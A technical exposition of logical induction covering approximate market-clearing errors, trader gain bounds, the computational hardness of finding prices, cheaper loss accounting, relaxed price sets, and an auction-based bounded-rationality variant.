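### Why approximate prices are enough

A market's prices must be rational numbers, but the prices that leave no profit may be irrational. Suppose the combined trader buys ½ − p² shares of a sentence at price p. It makes no trade only at the irrational price 1/√2, or about 0.7071. At 70 cents, it buys a hundredth of a share and gains 0.3 cents if the sentence is true.

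The algorithm allows a clearing error of up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. It could accept a price of 70 cents on day 8, when the limit is about 0.39 cents, but not on day 9, when the limit falls to about 0.2 cents. A price of 70.7 cents would be accurate enough until day 14.

There are always rational prices within the limit. For each way of making the sentences in the order true or false, the trader's gain varies continuously with the prices. There are finitely many ways, so the largest gain also varies continuously. It is at most zero at the fixed point, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ in some region around that point, and every such region contains rational prices. The algorithm tries rational price lists in turn until one is within the limit, which can take an enormous amount of computation.

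The online post *market logic i* sketches a similar market but assumes that prices clear the market exactly. In its example, Alice wants to invest 70 cents in a good that will be worth between 0 and $1, and Bob wants to bet 30 cents against it. At a price of 70 cents, Alice buys one share and Bob sells one, so the market-maker has no risk. If both spend the same sums at a price of 69 cents, Alice buys about 1.014 shares and Bob sells about 0.968. The market-maker has to cover the difference and could lose about 1.4 cents. At 70.01 cents, it could lose about 0.03 cents.

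The post also allows traders to switch abruptly from buying to selling at some price, as long as they accept any amount in between at that exact price. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that return a range of values, still guarantees prices that clear exactly, but nearly correct prices may no longer be good enough. For example, a trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one above can gain 50.01 cents at a price of 49.99 cents. Logical induction's tolerance for approximate prices therefore depends on continuous orders, not just on the existence of a fixed point. Another post, *counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, also uses Kakutani's theorem and needs a separate argument that only a tiny gain is possible near the fixed point.

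The proof that the combined trader doesn't exploit the market uses only one fact about the limits of 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which is that they add up to at most $1. Any other errors with a finite sum would also work. For example, the limit on day n could be 1/n² dollars, or the algorithm could accept an error of $5 on one difficult day. The algorithm could even let the combined trader win back money it had already lost in every plausible world, because the proof only needs a bound on the trader's running total.

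### Weights and loss limits

On day k, the combined trader adds copies of trader k, each with its own loss limit. A copy with limit b makes the same trades as the original unless they could bring its net loss above b dollars in some plausible world. In that case, it reduces its order or stops trading.

With weights of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, the copy of trader 3 with a $5 limit has weight 1/256, so when the original would buy one share, the combined trader buys 1/256 of a share for that copy. The weights of all the copies sum to 1. If every copy lost its full limit, the combined trader would lose $2, because the sum of b · 2⁻ᵇ over all b is 2.

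The revealed theorems affect prices only through the loss limits. The search for prices limits the combined trader's gain in every world, including worlds where a proved theorem is false. Once φ has been proved, a trader that keeps selling φ below $1 loses money in every plausible world and eventually reaches its limit. A trader that buys φ can't lose, so its copies continue to place full orders and push the price up.

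### How much one trader can gain

Two of the paper's lemmas together limit how much any trader can gain, although Garrabrant and colleagues use them only to show that the gain is finite. If trader k's trades from day k onwards never put it b or more dollars behind, its copy with limit b makes the same trades. Let G be the copy's gain by day n in some plausible world, before weighting, and let E be the sum of the clearing errors up to that day.

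The other copies can lose at most $2 between them, so the combined trader is worth at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · G − 2. It is also worth at most E. Therefore

G ≤ 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ · (2 + E).

The original trader may also have gained something before day k, but that amount is fixed. With the algorithm's own limits, E is less than $1, so a trader with k + b = 10 can gain at most $3,072 after it joins, and one with k + b = 20 can gain at most about $3.1 million.

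Eliminating every clearing error would reduce the bound only from 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ to 2 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, because most of the bound comes from what the other traders can lose.

A trader's position on the list matters far more. If the list is ordered by program length, a 30-bit program might be around position one billion, and the bound on its gain would have about 300 million digits. A designer could list useful traders first or use weights that fall more slowly. The proof works with any positive weights for which the weighted loss limits have a finite sum. For example, replacing 2⁻ᵏ with 1/(k(k + 1)) keeps the greatest total loss at $2 and reduces the billionth trader's bound to about 6 × 10¹⁸ dollars, if its loss limit is $1.

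### Errors that shrink too slowly

The table applies the bound to a trader with k + b = 10, leaving out anything it gained before it joined.

| Clearing error on day n | Total error by day one million | Most the trader can gain by day one million | By day one billion | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ⁿ dollars | $1 | $3,072 | $3,072 | Holds |
| 1/n² dollars | $1.64 | $3,732 | $3,732 | Holds |
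| 1/n dollars | $14.39 | $16,786 | $23,860 | May fail |
| A constant $0.000001 | $1 | $3,072 | $1,026,048 | May fail |

Allowing an error of 1/n² on day n instead of 2⁻ⁿ raises the bound by about a fifth. On day 1,000, the looser limit is a millionth of a dollar, while the stricter one is about 10⁻³⁰¹ dollars. For a system that runs for a million days, a constant error of a millionth of a dollar per day gives the same bound as 2⁻ⁿ, and it loosens the bound substantially only after that.

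The criterion can fail in the last two rows even if prices are very accurate. Suppose φ has been proved and the only active trader, with weight 1/1,024, buys one share of φ every day. With a constant clearing error of a millionth of a dollar, the price can stay about 0.1 cents below $1 forever, so the trader gains about 0.1 cents a day and exploits the market. With an error of 1/n on day n, the price can be 1,024/n dollars too low once n is large enough, so the trader's total gain grows like the logarithm of n, as it did with the earlier price of 1 − 1/n dollars.

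Other forecasting methods can tolerate a constant error because they have a different goal. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey algorithms that choose each forecast to offset past errors, which keeps the average error over T forecasts below M/√T for some constant M. The algorithms do this by looking for a point where a function that summarizes past errors is zero. Perdomo and Recht note that an approximate zero is enough if its error shrinks like one over a polynomial in the number of forecasts so far.

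A constant error ε doesn't change the rate either. It adds at most 2ε per forecast to the square of the total error, which the proof already allows to grow by M² per forecast. The bound on the average error therefore rises only to √(M² + 2ε)/√T, an increase of about 1% if M is 1 and ε is 0.01. Logical induction, by contrast, limits a trader's total gain, so small daily gains add up.

A crude search can also work well in practice. In an experiment with 1,000 random bits, Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times, which leaves an interval about 0.001 wide. The forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a one from the number of ones so far.

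### How often prices can be wrong

The bound on a trader's gain also limits how often prices can be wrong. Suppose that φₙ is always a theorem, that its proof appears by day n + 1, and that a trader with k + b = 10 buys one share of φₙ whenever it costs 95 cents or less on day n. It gains at least 5 cents each time, so by day n this can happen on at most

20 · 1,024 · (2 + E)

days after the trader joins.

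With the original limits, the price can be at least 5 cents too low on at most 61,440 days in total. If the clearing error is 1/n, the price can be this low on up to about 336,000 of the first million days, but only about 477,000 of the first billion, so underpricing this large becomes rare but may never stop. With a constant clearing error of a millionth of a dollar, the bound is about 41,000 days plus 2% of all days, so the price may be this low on about one day in 50 forever.

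Even such a small clearing error can allow a price to be off by 5 cents, because other traders' losses can offset the theorem buyer's gain. With a weight of 1/1,024, the theorem buyer's purchase adds about 0.00005 dollars to the combined trader's gain, almost 50 times the limit. The algorithm can accept that price only if other traders lose nearly as much on the same day, for example by selling φₙ. If the clearing errors have a finite sum, these traders eventually run out of money, but a constant error lets them recover their losses. After weighting, they can together gain a millionth of a dollar on each of 48 days and lose it all to the theorem buyer on the next.

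The 2% figure applies to a trader that always buys one share. A trader that starts with $1 and buys as many shares as it has dollars does much better. Its wealth grows by at least 5% every time the price is 95 cents or less, so it has at least 1.05ᴺ dollars after N such days. If k + b is 10 for this trader too, a constant error of a millionth of a dollar allows at most 164 such days by day one million and 283 by day one billion. The 2% figure therefore matters mainly if a designer caps the size of orders or excludes traders that need past prices to track their wealth.

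Neither trader helps much if proofs take a long time. Suppose the proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ, as in the earlier example of a slow program. A trader that buys φ₄ on day 4 can complete only two bets by day one billion. Even if it reinvests its gains, they grow much more slowly than the logarithm of n. With a clearing error of 1/n, the bound on its gains grows faster than the gains, so the bound can't rule out a price of 95 cents every day. If the clearing errors have a finite sum, the trader's gains would eventually exceed the bound, so the price can't stay that low.

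"Eventually" can still be extremely late. With ε = 0.01 and k + b = 20, the bound allows the provability trader to buy hundreds of millions of shares. If it waits for each proof before buying the next share, a purchase on day n is followed by the next on day 2^n. This trader alone therefore can't guarantee accurate prices until a day whose number is a tower of hundreds of millions of 2s.

### Convergence after a proof

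These bounds are consistent with the theorem that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a date by which its price will have settled near $1, because they apply only once a proof has appeared.

Consider a trader that searches for a proof of φ and, once it has confirmed one, buys a share of φ whenever the price is below 1 − ε. It can't lose, and it gains more than ε each time. Under the original clearing limits, the number of such days after the trader has confirmed the proof and joined the market is therefore at most

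3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ/ε.

If k + b is 20 and ε is 0.01, this is about 3 × 10⁸ days. The trader's program contains the sentence φ, so k depends on φ.

This limits the number of days with a low price but not when they occur. The last one could be on day 10¹⁰⁰. A trader with larger orders can provide a date. Once it has confirmed the proof, let it buy 2ⁿ shares of φ on each day n, whatever the price. It can't lose, so its gain on any single day is at most its total gain, and the price on day n is at most

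3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ/2ⁿ

dollars below $1. If k + b is 20, the price is at least 99 cents on every day from day 29 onwards, provided that the trader has joined and confirmed the proof by then. If the trader confirms the proof on day 5,000, the price is at least 99 cents from day 5,000 onwards.

A cap on the size of orders would exclude this trader and leave only the bound on the number of days.

To turn this into a date for an arbitrary provable sentence, we would need a limit on how long its proof could take to appear. No computable function of the sentence gives such a limit. If one did, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting until that day and checking for a proof. A date for the price would also let us decide provability, by the method described earlier.

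The bounds in this section come from the algorithm's weights and clearing errors, and they don't hold for every logical inductor. Changing the price of a proved theorem to 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days of the algorithm's market would violate these bounds, but the changed market would still be a logical inductor.

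## The cost of computing prices and traders' wealth

Each day, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm has to find prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing and work out how much each trader could have lost so far. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that both calculations finish, but they don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

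### Trying every price list

Suppose that on day 10 the combined trader trades in five sentences and orders at most one share of each. Its orders have slope 9, meaning that changing the prices by at most x changes each order by at most 9x shares. The clearing error must be at most 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, or about 0.1 cents.

The algorithm could try every point on an evenly spaced grid of prices. By the fixed-point lemma, there are prices at which the trader gains nothing. Let h be the largest difference between any of these prices and the matching price at the nearest grid point. Moving to that grid point changes the gain on each sentence by at most h because the shares cost a different amount, and by at most 9h because the order changes. For five sentences, the total change is at most 50h. If 50h is 2⁻¹⁰, then h is 1/51,200, so neighbouring grid prices can be 1/25,600 of a dollar apart. The grid then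 has 25,601⁵ points, or about 10²². A computer that checked a billion points a second could need 350,000 years.

Checking a single point takes little computation. The search allows every combination of true and false, even impossible ones, so it can treat each sentence separately. If the trader orders x shares of a sentence at price p, the most it can gain on them is the larger of (1 − p)x and −px. Adding these maximum gains for the five sentences gives the clearing error without checking all 32 combinations.

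The problem is the number of grid points, which grows quickly with the number of sentences and the day. With ten sentences instead of five, the grid has about 10⁴⁷ points. With five sentences on day 100, it has about 10¹⁵⁷, or about 10²⁷ under the looser limit of 1/n² dollars.

### One sentence at a time

If the trader deals in only one sentence, the algorithm can find the price as Vovk and colleagues find a forecast. If a price of $0 or $1 already leaves the trader no gain, the algorithm uses that price. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the interval between $0 and $1, keeping the half in which the order changes from buying to selling. With slope 9, the price on day 10 has to be within 1/10,240 of a point where the order is zero, and thirteen halvings are enough. On day 100, about 103 halvings are enough.

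Perdomo and Recht use the same search and also keep a running sum of past errors, so the computation needed for each trial doesn't grow with the number of past forecasts.

The same method can price five sentences one at a time if the order for each depends only on its own price that day. Allowing each sentence a fifth of the total error requires 15 halvings per sentence, so about 75 trials replace the 10²² grid points. The method also works if the orders form a chain. For example, the introspection traders read the price of φ but trade only ψ, so the algorithm can price φ first and then ψ if nothing else links the two sentences.

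Adjusting one price at a time can fail if the orders form a loop, with each order depending on the other sentence's price. Let φ cost p and ψ cost q, and suppose the combined trader buys q − ½ shares of φ and ½ − p shares of ψ, where negative numbers mean sales. Only prices of 50 cents each clear this market. If both prices start at $1, the trader sells ψ whatever its price, so q falls to $0. The trader then sells φ whatever its price, so p falls to $0. Next it buys ψ until q is back at $1, then φ until p is back at $1, and the cycle repeats forever. At each of the four pairs of prices, the trader can gain 50 cents in some world. Limiting each trader to one sentence would not help, because two traders could place the two orders.

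### Games inside a market

The looping orders are a translation of matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of probabilities for each player's actions such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

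Any game with two actions per player translates into orders this way. The price of φᵢ stands for the probability that player i takes action 1, and the trader orders one share of φᵢ for each dollar that player i would gain by taking action 1 instead of action 0. Prices that clear the market exactly are an equilibrium of the game. The clearing error is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to their best action.

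So a method that clears every market also finds equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) points out that Nash's proof that equilibria exist relies on Brouwer's theorem and gives no way to find them. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of finding them with *PPAD*, a class of problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, an enormous network is made up of separate one-way paths, and a short program gives the points just before and after any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. Finding Nash equilibria and finding Brouwer fixed points are both PPAD-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time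 method for either.

A larger clearing error does not remove the difficulty. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, study the problem of finding a point x in a set such that

F(x) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ in the set,

which they call a *variational inequality*. The search for prices has this form if x is a price list, F(x) is minus the trader's order, and the set is the cube of all price lists. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem is hard even if F is linear and the solution may be off by a fixed amount. They also cite lower bounds that assume no conjecture, for methods that can only try points and observe F there.

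Even an allowed error that grows in proportion to the number of sentences can be too strict. The MIT lecture notes *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) describe circuits whose gates compute numbers between 0 and 1 from each other's outputs, possibly in loops. Finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-complete (both PPAD-hard and in PPAD). A trader can represent a gate with output g by buying g − p shares of a sentence priced at p, with a steep formula for gates that compare two numbers. If p differs from g by d, the trader can gain at least d². A clearing error that averages a hundredth of a cent per sentence therefore leaves at most 1% of the gates off by more than 10 cents.

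*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes a conjecture that it is PPAD-hard even to approximately satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of the gates. OpenAI announced a proof in 2026, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". If the conjecture holds, even getting the average error per sentence down to some fixed level is hard in general.

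Calibrated forecasting faces the same obstacle. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) consider deterministic forecasts of an event with d possible outcomes, and test calibration with continuous weights, as logical induction does. They show that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD if a forecaster could reach a calibration error of εᶜ, for some fixed c > 0 and every precision ε, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

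In the proof, the forecaster predicts the moves of two players, and each player responds with a slightly smoothed best reply to the forecast of the other's move. A calibrated forecast has to match the moves it leads to, so a forecast from a randomly chosen round gives an approximate equilibrium with probability above one half. This result doesn't limit forecasts of a single yes-or-no event, which bisection can compute. It also doesn't directly limit logical inductors, because their calibration guarantees have no deadline.

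### Traders whose orders are easy to clear

These hardness results apply to a method that must clear any order it receives. The algorithm for a logical inductor receives only one order a day, determined by its list of traders. Some polynomial-time traders submit a hard game every day, but the combined trader mixes their orders with those of many others, and the resulting prices need not solve any of the games. PPAD-hardness alone therefore doesn't show that a particular logical inductor is slow to compute. A designer can choose traders whose orders are easy to clear, but faces the general problem if users can add arbitrary traders.

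The coherence traders are an example. Let φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" have prices p, q and r, and let the gap Δ be p + q − r. For each sentence, the trader's order is the rate at which ½Δ² falls as the sentence's price rises. If all the traders are of this kind, the prices that minimize the weighted sum of their squared gaps clear the market. Finding these prices is a convex problem, like fitting a line by least squares, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time.

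The problem stays convex if the designer adds traders whose order for each sentence depends only on that sentence's price that day and never increases as the price rises. The traders for convergence, provability induction and paradox resistance all qualify. A loss limit can break this condition because it scales an order according to the day's prices. The designer can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, based on the most the order could lose at any prices.

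Gradual price adjustments also work for such traders. In the double-negation example, the full adjustment swaps prices of 30 and 70 cents forever, but half the adjustment moves both prices to 50 cents in one step.

A wider class of orders is *monotone*, which means that when prices change from one list to another, the sum of each price change times the change in that sentence's order is never positive. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓₚ-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) describes an algorithm that either solves a variational inequality approximately or returns two points that prove the problem is not monotone. It runs in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and digits of accuracy. The looping orders for φ and ψ are monotone, so this algorithm finds the prices that the one-at-a-time method fails to find.

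*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) covers an even wider class. For a market, the Minty condition requires some fixed list of share values at which the day's order loses no money, whatever the prices.

Introspection traders can break monotonicity because their order for ψ may rise with the price of φ. Pricing in a chain works when they are the only traders, but adding coherence traders can create a market that neither method covers.

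### Drawing prices at random

Zhang and colleagues also make the problem easier by changing what counts as a solution. The market publishes a price list drawn at random from a chosen distribution, instead of one fixed list, and the trader's gain has to be close to zero only on average. In the looping example, the market can draw each of the four stops with equal probability. The trader then gains 50 cents on one stop, loses 50 cents on another and breaks even on the other two, whichever sentences are true.

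Such a distribution always exists, and the time needed to find one is polynomial in the number of sentences and in log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed average gain. For the original limit of 2⁻ⁿ dollars, the time is therefore polynomial in the number of sentences and n, because log₂(1/2⁻ⁿ) = n. The orders don't have to be continuous either. If a trader buys one share below 50 cents and sells one above, the market can set the price at 49.99 or 50.01 cents with equal probability, and the trader gains only 0.01 cents on average.

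Zhang and colleagues say that the fast algorithm is slow in practice. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a simpler alternative. Applied to a market, it raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, in small steps, then picks at random one of the price lists produced along the way. For the five sentences on day 10, the standard bound for this method is 5/√K dollars after K steps, so about 26 million steps are enough, whatever the slope of the orders. Day 20 takes about a million times as many steps.

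Farina and Perdomo use random forecasts to pass infinitely many statistical tests, with a total error that grows like the square root of the number of forecasts. This is compatible with Hazan and Kakade's result, which is about deterministic forecasts and a different measure of calibration.

For logical induction, guaranteeing a small average gain is weaker than guaranteeing a small gain every time. If the looping orders recur every day, the trader's total follows a random walk, and by day one million the total is typically about $350 above or below zero. Under the original algorithm, the combined trader never gains more than $1 in total.

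A similar relaxation, the *expected fixed point*, is too weak to prevent a trader from profiting. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding expected fixed points, which are distributions whose average barely changes when a map is applied to every point. For the price-adjustment map and the double-negation trader, one expected fixed point chooses with equal probability between two price lists, 30 and 70 cents or 70 and 30 cents, but the trader gains 16 cents on either list.

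### Tracking what each trader could lose

The algorithm enforces a loss limit by comparing how much more a copy of a trader can lose in each plausible world with how much the day's order would lose there. Suppose a copy with a $1 limit is already down 60 cents in some world, and the order would lose another 80 cents there. The copy can lose only 40 cents more, so it places half the order, or less if half would exceed the limit in another plausible world.

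A sentence is *basic* if it isn't built from other sentences with "and", "or", "not" and so on. With m basic sentences there can be 2ᵐ plausible worlds, so a trader that buys one new independent sentence every day can double the number of worlds each day. The day's loss also depends on the day's prices, so the algorithm writes the comparison for every world into the order. The search for prices must then evaluate all of them for each price list it tries.

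If a trader's 50 basic sentences form ten groups of five, with no theorem or share linking one group to another, its worst loss is the sum of the worst losses in each group. Finding it requires checking 32 cases per group, or 320 in total.

Checking whether a trader has lost more than b dollars in some plausible world is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026 according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

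Algorithms published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 improved the worst case. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that they count all the solutions of a formula with n variables and clauses of fixed length in time

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent eventually becomes much smaller than n, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant factor, it is still about 0.97n for a million variables.

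### Cheaper accounts

A designer can also estimate traders' losses instead of calculating them exactly. An estimate that is too high stops some traders too early but keeps the combined trader's losses bounded. The proof that traders can't exploit the market fails if the estimate is too low.

| Estimate of a trader's worst loss | Possible error | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Credit a share only after a proof | Too high | One lookup per sentence |
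| Check a sample of worlds | Too low | One calculation per sampled world |
| Find the worst case in a relaxed set | Too high | A linear program |

The rule in the first row counts a purchase as a loss until the deductive process proves the sentence, and a sale as a debt of $1 per share until the process refutes the sentence. Traders that buy theorems can still operate, since every proof restores their funds. The convergence trader can too, because it sells the same sentence it bought and takes its profit in cash. The non-dogmatism trader never spends more than $1, so it doesn't need credit.

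Arbitrage between undecidable sentences no longer pays. Suppose an undecidable sentence C costs 40 cents and "not C" costs 50 cents. The pair costs 90 cents and is certain to be worth $1, but the process never proves either sentence, so the accounts never include the dollar. A copy with a $1 limit can buy only one pair and part of another.

The usual proof of coherence then fails, and coherence itself fails in a small market. If the market prices only C and "not C", at 40 and 50 cents forever, a copy with limit b can never gain more than 1.5b dollars, because its best bet, C, gains 60 cents for every 40 cents at risk. No copy can therefore make unbounded gains, even though the two prices add up to 90 cents instead of a dollar.

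A designer could fix this case by letting traders exchange one share of C and one share of "not C" for $1, but other bundles would need their own rules.

Checking a sample of worlds gives traders credit for hedges, but it can miss rare worlds in which a trader loses heavily. Suppose a trader sells one share a day of "all 20 of these sentences are true" for 1 cent, and the 20 sentences are independent and undecidable. The trader loses money in only one of about a million combinations of truth values, and a sample of 1,000 random combinations has about a 0.1% chance of including it. If the designer keeps using the same sample, the accounts will probably never show a loss, and the trader can keep selling until the price is 0, which violates non-dogmatism.

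Drawing a fresh sample every day would find the losing combination after about 1,050 days on average. By then, a copy with a $1 limit would have lost more than $1,000 in that world. With 50 sentences, the average wait would be about 10¹² days.

### Relaxed price sets

*Combinatorial prediction markets*, in which people bet on combinations of events, have the same problem of exponentially many worlds. A program called an automated market maker quotes a price for every bet and changes it after each trade. The standard method, the logarithmic market scoring rule, calculates a price by adding up the weights of all outcomes in which the bet pays.

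*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) proves that calculating these prices is *#P-hard*, even if every bet is an "and" or an "or" of two events. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result to another kind of market maker.

Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market on a basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible outcomes, estimated its prices by sampling. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2012) point out in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* that sampling can give two different prices for the same bet even if nobody has traded in between. Traders can profit from the difference.

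Abernethy and colleagues work with the set of coherent price lists instead. Each outcome corresponds to a list of 0s and 1s showing which bets pay, and the coherent price lists are the weighted averages of these lists. The market maker chooses prices from this set by convex optimization. If the set is too complicated to describe, Abernethy and colleagues replace it with a larger, simpler one. This allows some incoherent prices, but the market maker's possible loss stays bounded. A trader who finds a riskless profit can collect only a limited amount, because each purchase moves the prices.

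Bets on which of two horses will finish first show what a relaxed set can miss. Twenty horses can finish in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A relaxed set might require only that, for any horses A, B and C, "A beats B" and "B beats A" together cost $1, and "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" together cost between $1 and $2. For 20 horses, these requirements amount to 190 equations and 2,280 inequalities.

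With six horses, these rules already allow incoherent prices. Suppose that six claims cost $1 each: D beats B, D beats C, E beats A, E beats C, F beats A and F beats B. Their opposites cost nothing, and every other claim about two horses costs 50 cents. These prices satisfy all the rules. The six claims together with "A beats D", "B beats E" and "C beats F" cost $7.50, but at most seven of the nine can be true. For example, "A beats D", "D beats B", "B beats E" and "E beats A" can't all be true, because they form a circle. A trader that sells one share of each of the nine claims gains at least 50 cents.

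A logical inductor can also use a relaxed set. Let K be a set of price lists that satisfy some linear rules, and suppose K contains every plausible world. The fixed-point argument still works if the price-adjustment map sends adjusted prices to the nearest point in K instead of cutting them off at 0 and 1. It gives prices in K at which the combined trader gains nothing in any plausible world. These prices obey the rules exactly every day, without traders to enforce them, but finding them is still PPAD-hard in general.

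The same set, K, provides the third estimate in the table. A linear program finds the lowest value that a trader's holdings can have in K, which is never higher than their lowest value in a plausible world. If the rules require C and "not C" to add up to $1, the estimate counts each pair of these shares that a trader holds as worth $1.

A trader gets only partial credit for hedges that the rules don't fully capture. If the nine claims about horses cost $7.25, a trader who sells them gains at least 25 cents. But under K the trader could owe $7.50, so the accounts record a possible loss of 25 cents a day, and a copy of the trader with a $1 limit has to stop after four days.

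## What tractable variants keep and give up

Relaxing price sets and reducing the work of keeping accounts save computation within a market, while other proposals change the design itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) pointed out that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a running time for a variant that replaces the market with an auction.

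### An auction among hypotheses

In this setting, an agent chooses from a finite set of options each round, estimates its reward in advance, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and a designer can admit any set of them, such as all programs with a given time limit or all programs of up to eight megabytes.

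A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. First, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendations. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent chooses in round t between a sure payment x, which varies, and a bet that pays $1 if binary digit number 2ᵗ of π is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. That promise always holds, so the agent can estimate less than x only finitely often. Other hypotheses always recommend the bet and promise 49 cents, 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of the bet bring in 50 cents on average, so its estimates can't stay below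 any of these promises either. The agent also has to earn what it estimates, so in all but a vanishing share of rounds it must take the bet when x is below 50 cents and the sure payment when x is above that.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its reward estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has run out of wealth can eventually bid again.

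The agent doesn't have to compute a fixed point to run the auction, because it only compares bids. If each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes on the order of g(t) · q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The factor q(t) covers the extra steps as new hypotheses join, some of them with larger constant factors.

The agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses. If it were, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would keep rejecting a hypothesis that it had never tested.

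*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the main results about logical inductors and these agents as precise forms of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat the market. It also compares the auction to older reinforcement learning systems, which also let the highest bidder decide.

### What the auction gives up

The agent receives its reward before the next round, so the auction works only for questions answered by then. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out the same limit in other research on bounded rationality. If the proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ, a bet on φₙ can't be settled in round n. The agent therefore can't learn to trust theorems long before their proofs appear, and it can't bet on undecidable sentences.

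When sentences settle at once, the estimates behave much like prices. Suppose each round offers a single option, which pays $1 if φₙ is true. If every φₙ is a theorem, a hypothesis that always predicts $1 is always right, so the agent's estimate is exactly $1 in all but finitely many rounds. If every φₙ is refutable, the guarantee is weaker. The estimates must average zero in the long run, but the agent may still estimate $1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

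If the sentences are unpredictable and 10% of them are true, the estimate eventually stays above 9.9 cents, and the share of rounds in which it exceeds 11 cents tends to zero. The agent's calculations determine which rounds count as tests, so the proof requires the sentences to look random to programs with the agent's time limit, which is higher than the hypotheses' limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some version of their conditions implies coherence. A logical inductor's traders enforce coherence by buying "φ or ψ" and selling φ and ψ at the same time, but a hypothesis in this auction backs only one option at a time. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that auctioning several decisions at once could link them.

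The allowance has a similar effect to market-clearing errors. Those errors must have a finite sum, but each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance, as long as the average paid out per round goes to zero. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) dollars in round n. By round one million, the allowances total less than $24, so the estimates have exceeded the rewards by less than 0.003 cents per round on average.

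Learning with such a small allowance can be extremely slow. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises 50 cents and recommends an option that always pays 50 cents, while hypothesis 10 promises 60 cents and recommends one that always pays 60 cents. No other hypothesis promises anything, and ties go to the lower-numbered hypothesis. Hypothesis 10 can't win until its allowance adds up to more than 50 cents, which takes until about round 3 × 10²¹. After one win, it has 60 cents and wins every later round.

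A larger allowance of 1/(√n · i²) lets hypothesis 10 win after about 660 rounds. By round one million, the estimates may then exceed the rewards by a total of up to about $3,300, which averages a third of a cent per round. The running time per round is nearly the same with either allowance.

Self-reference causes the agent little trouble. Suppose that in each round it chooses between a sure 50 cents and an option that pays $1 if the agent's program takes the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. It learns to take the 50 cents in nearly every round, because a hypothesis that predicts 50 cents for doing so proves correct. The agent never has to work out what the other option would have paid.

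Choosing the option with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor doesn't work as well, because the inductor's prices aren't reliable for choices the agent doesn't make. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their kind of agent from a logical inductor by having the agent make some choices at random.

### Prices from an oracle

*Bounded oracle induction* keeps the market but assumes a *bounded reflective oracle* that finds the prices. A reflective oracle answers questions about randomized programs, such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability above 30%, even if that program consults the oracle itself. If the probability is exactly 30%, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. A bounded reflective oracle answers only questions about programs with a fixed time limit.

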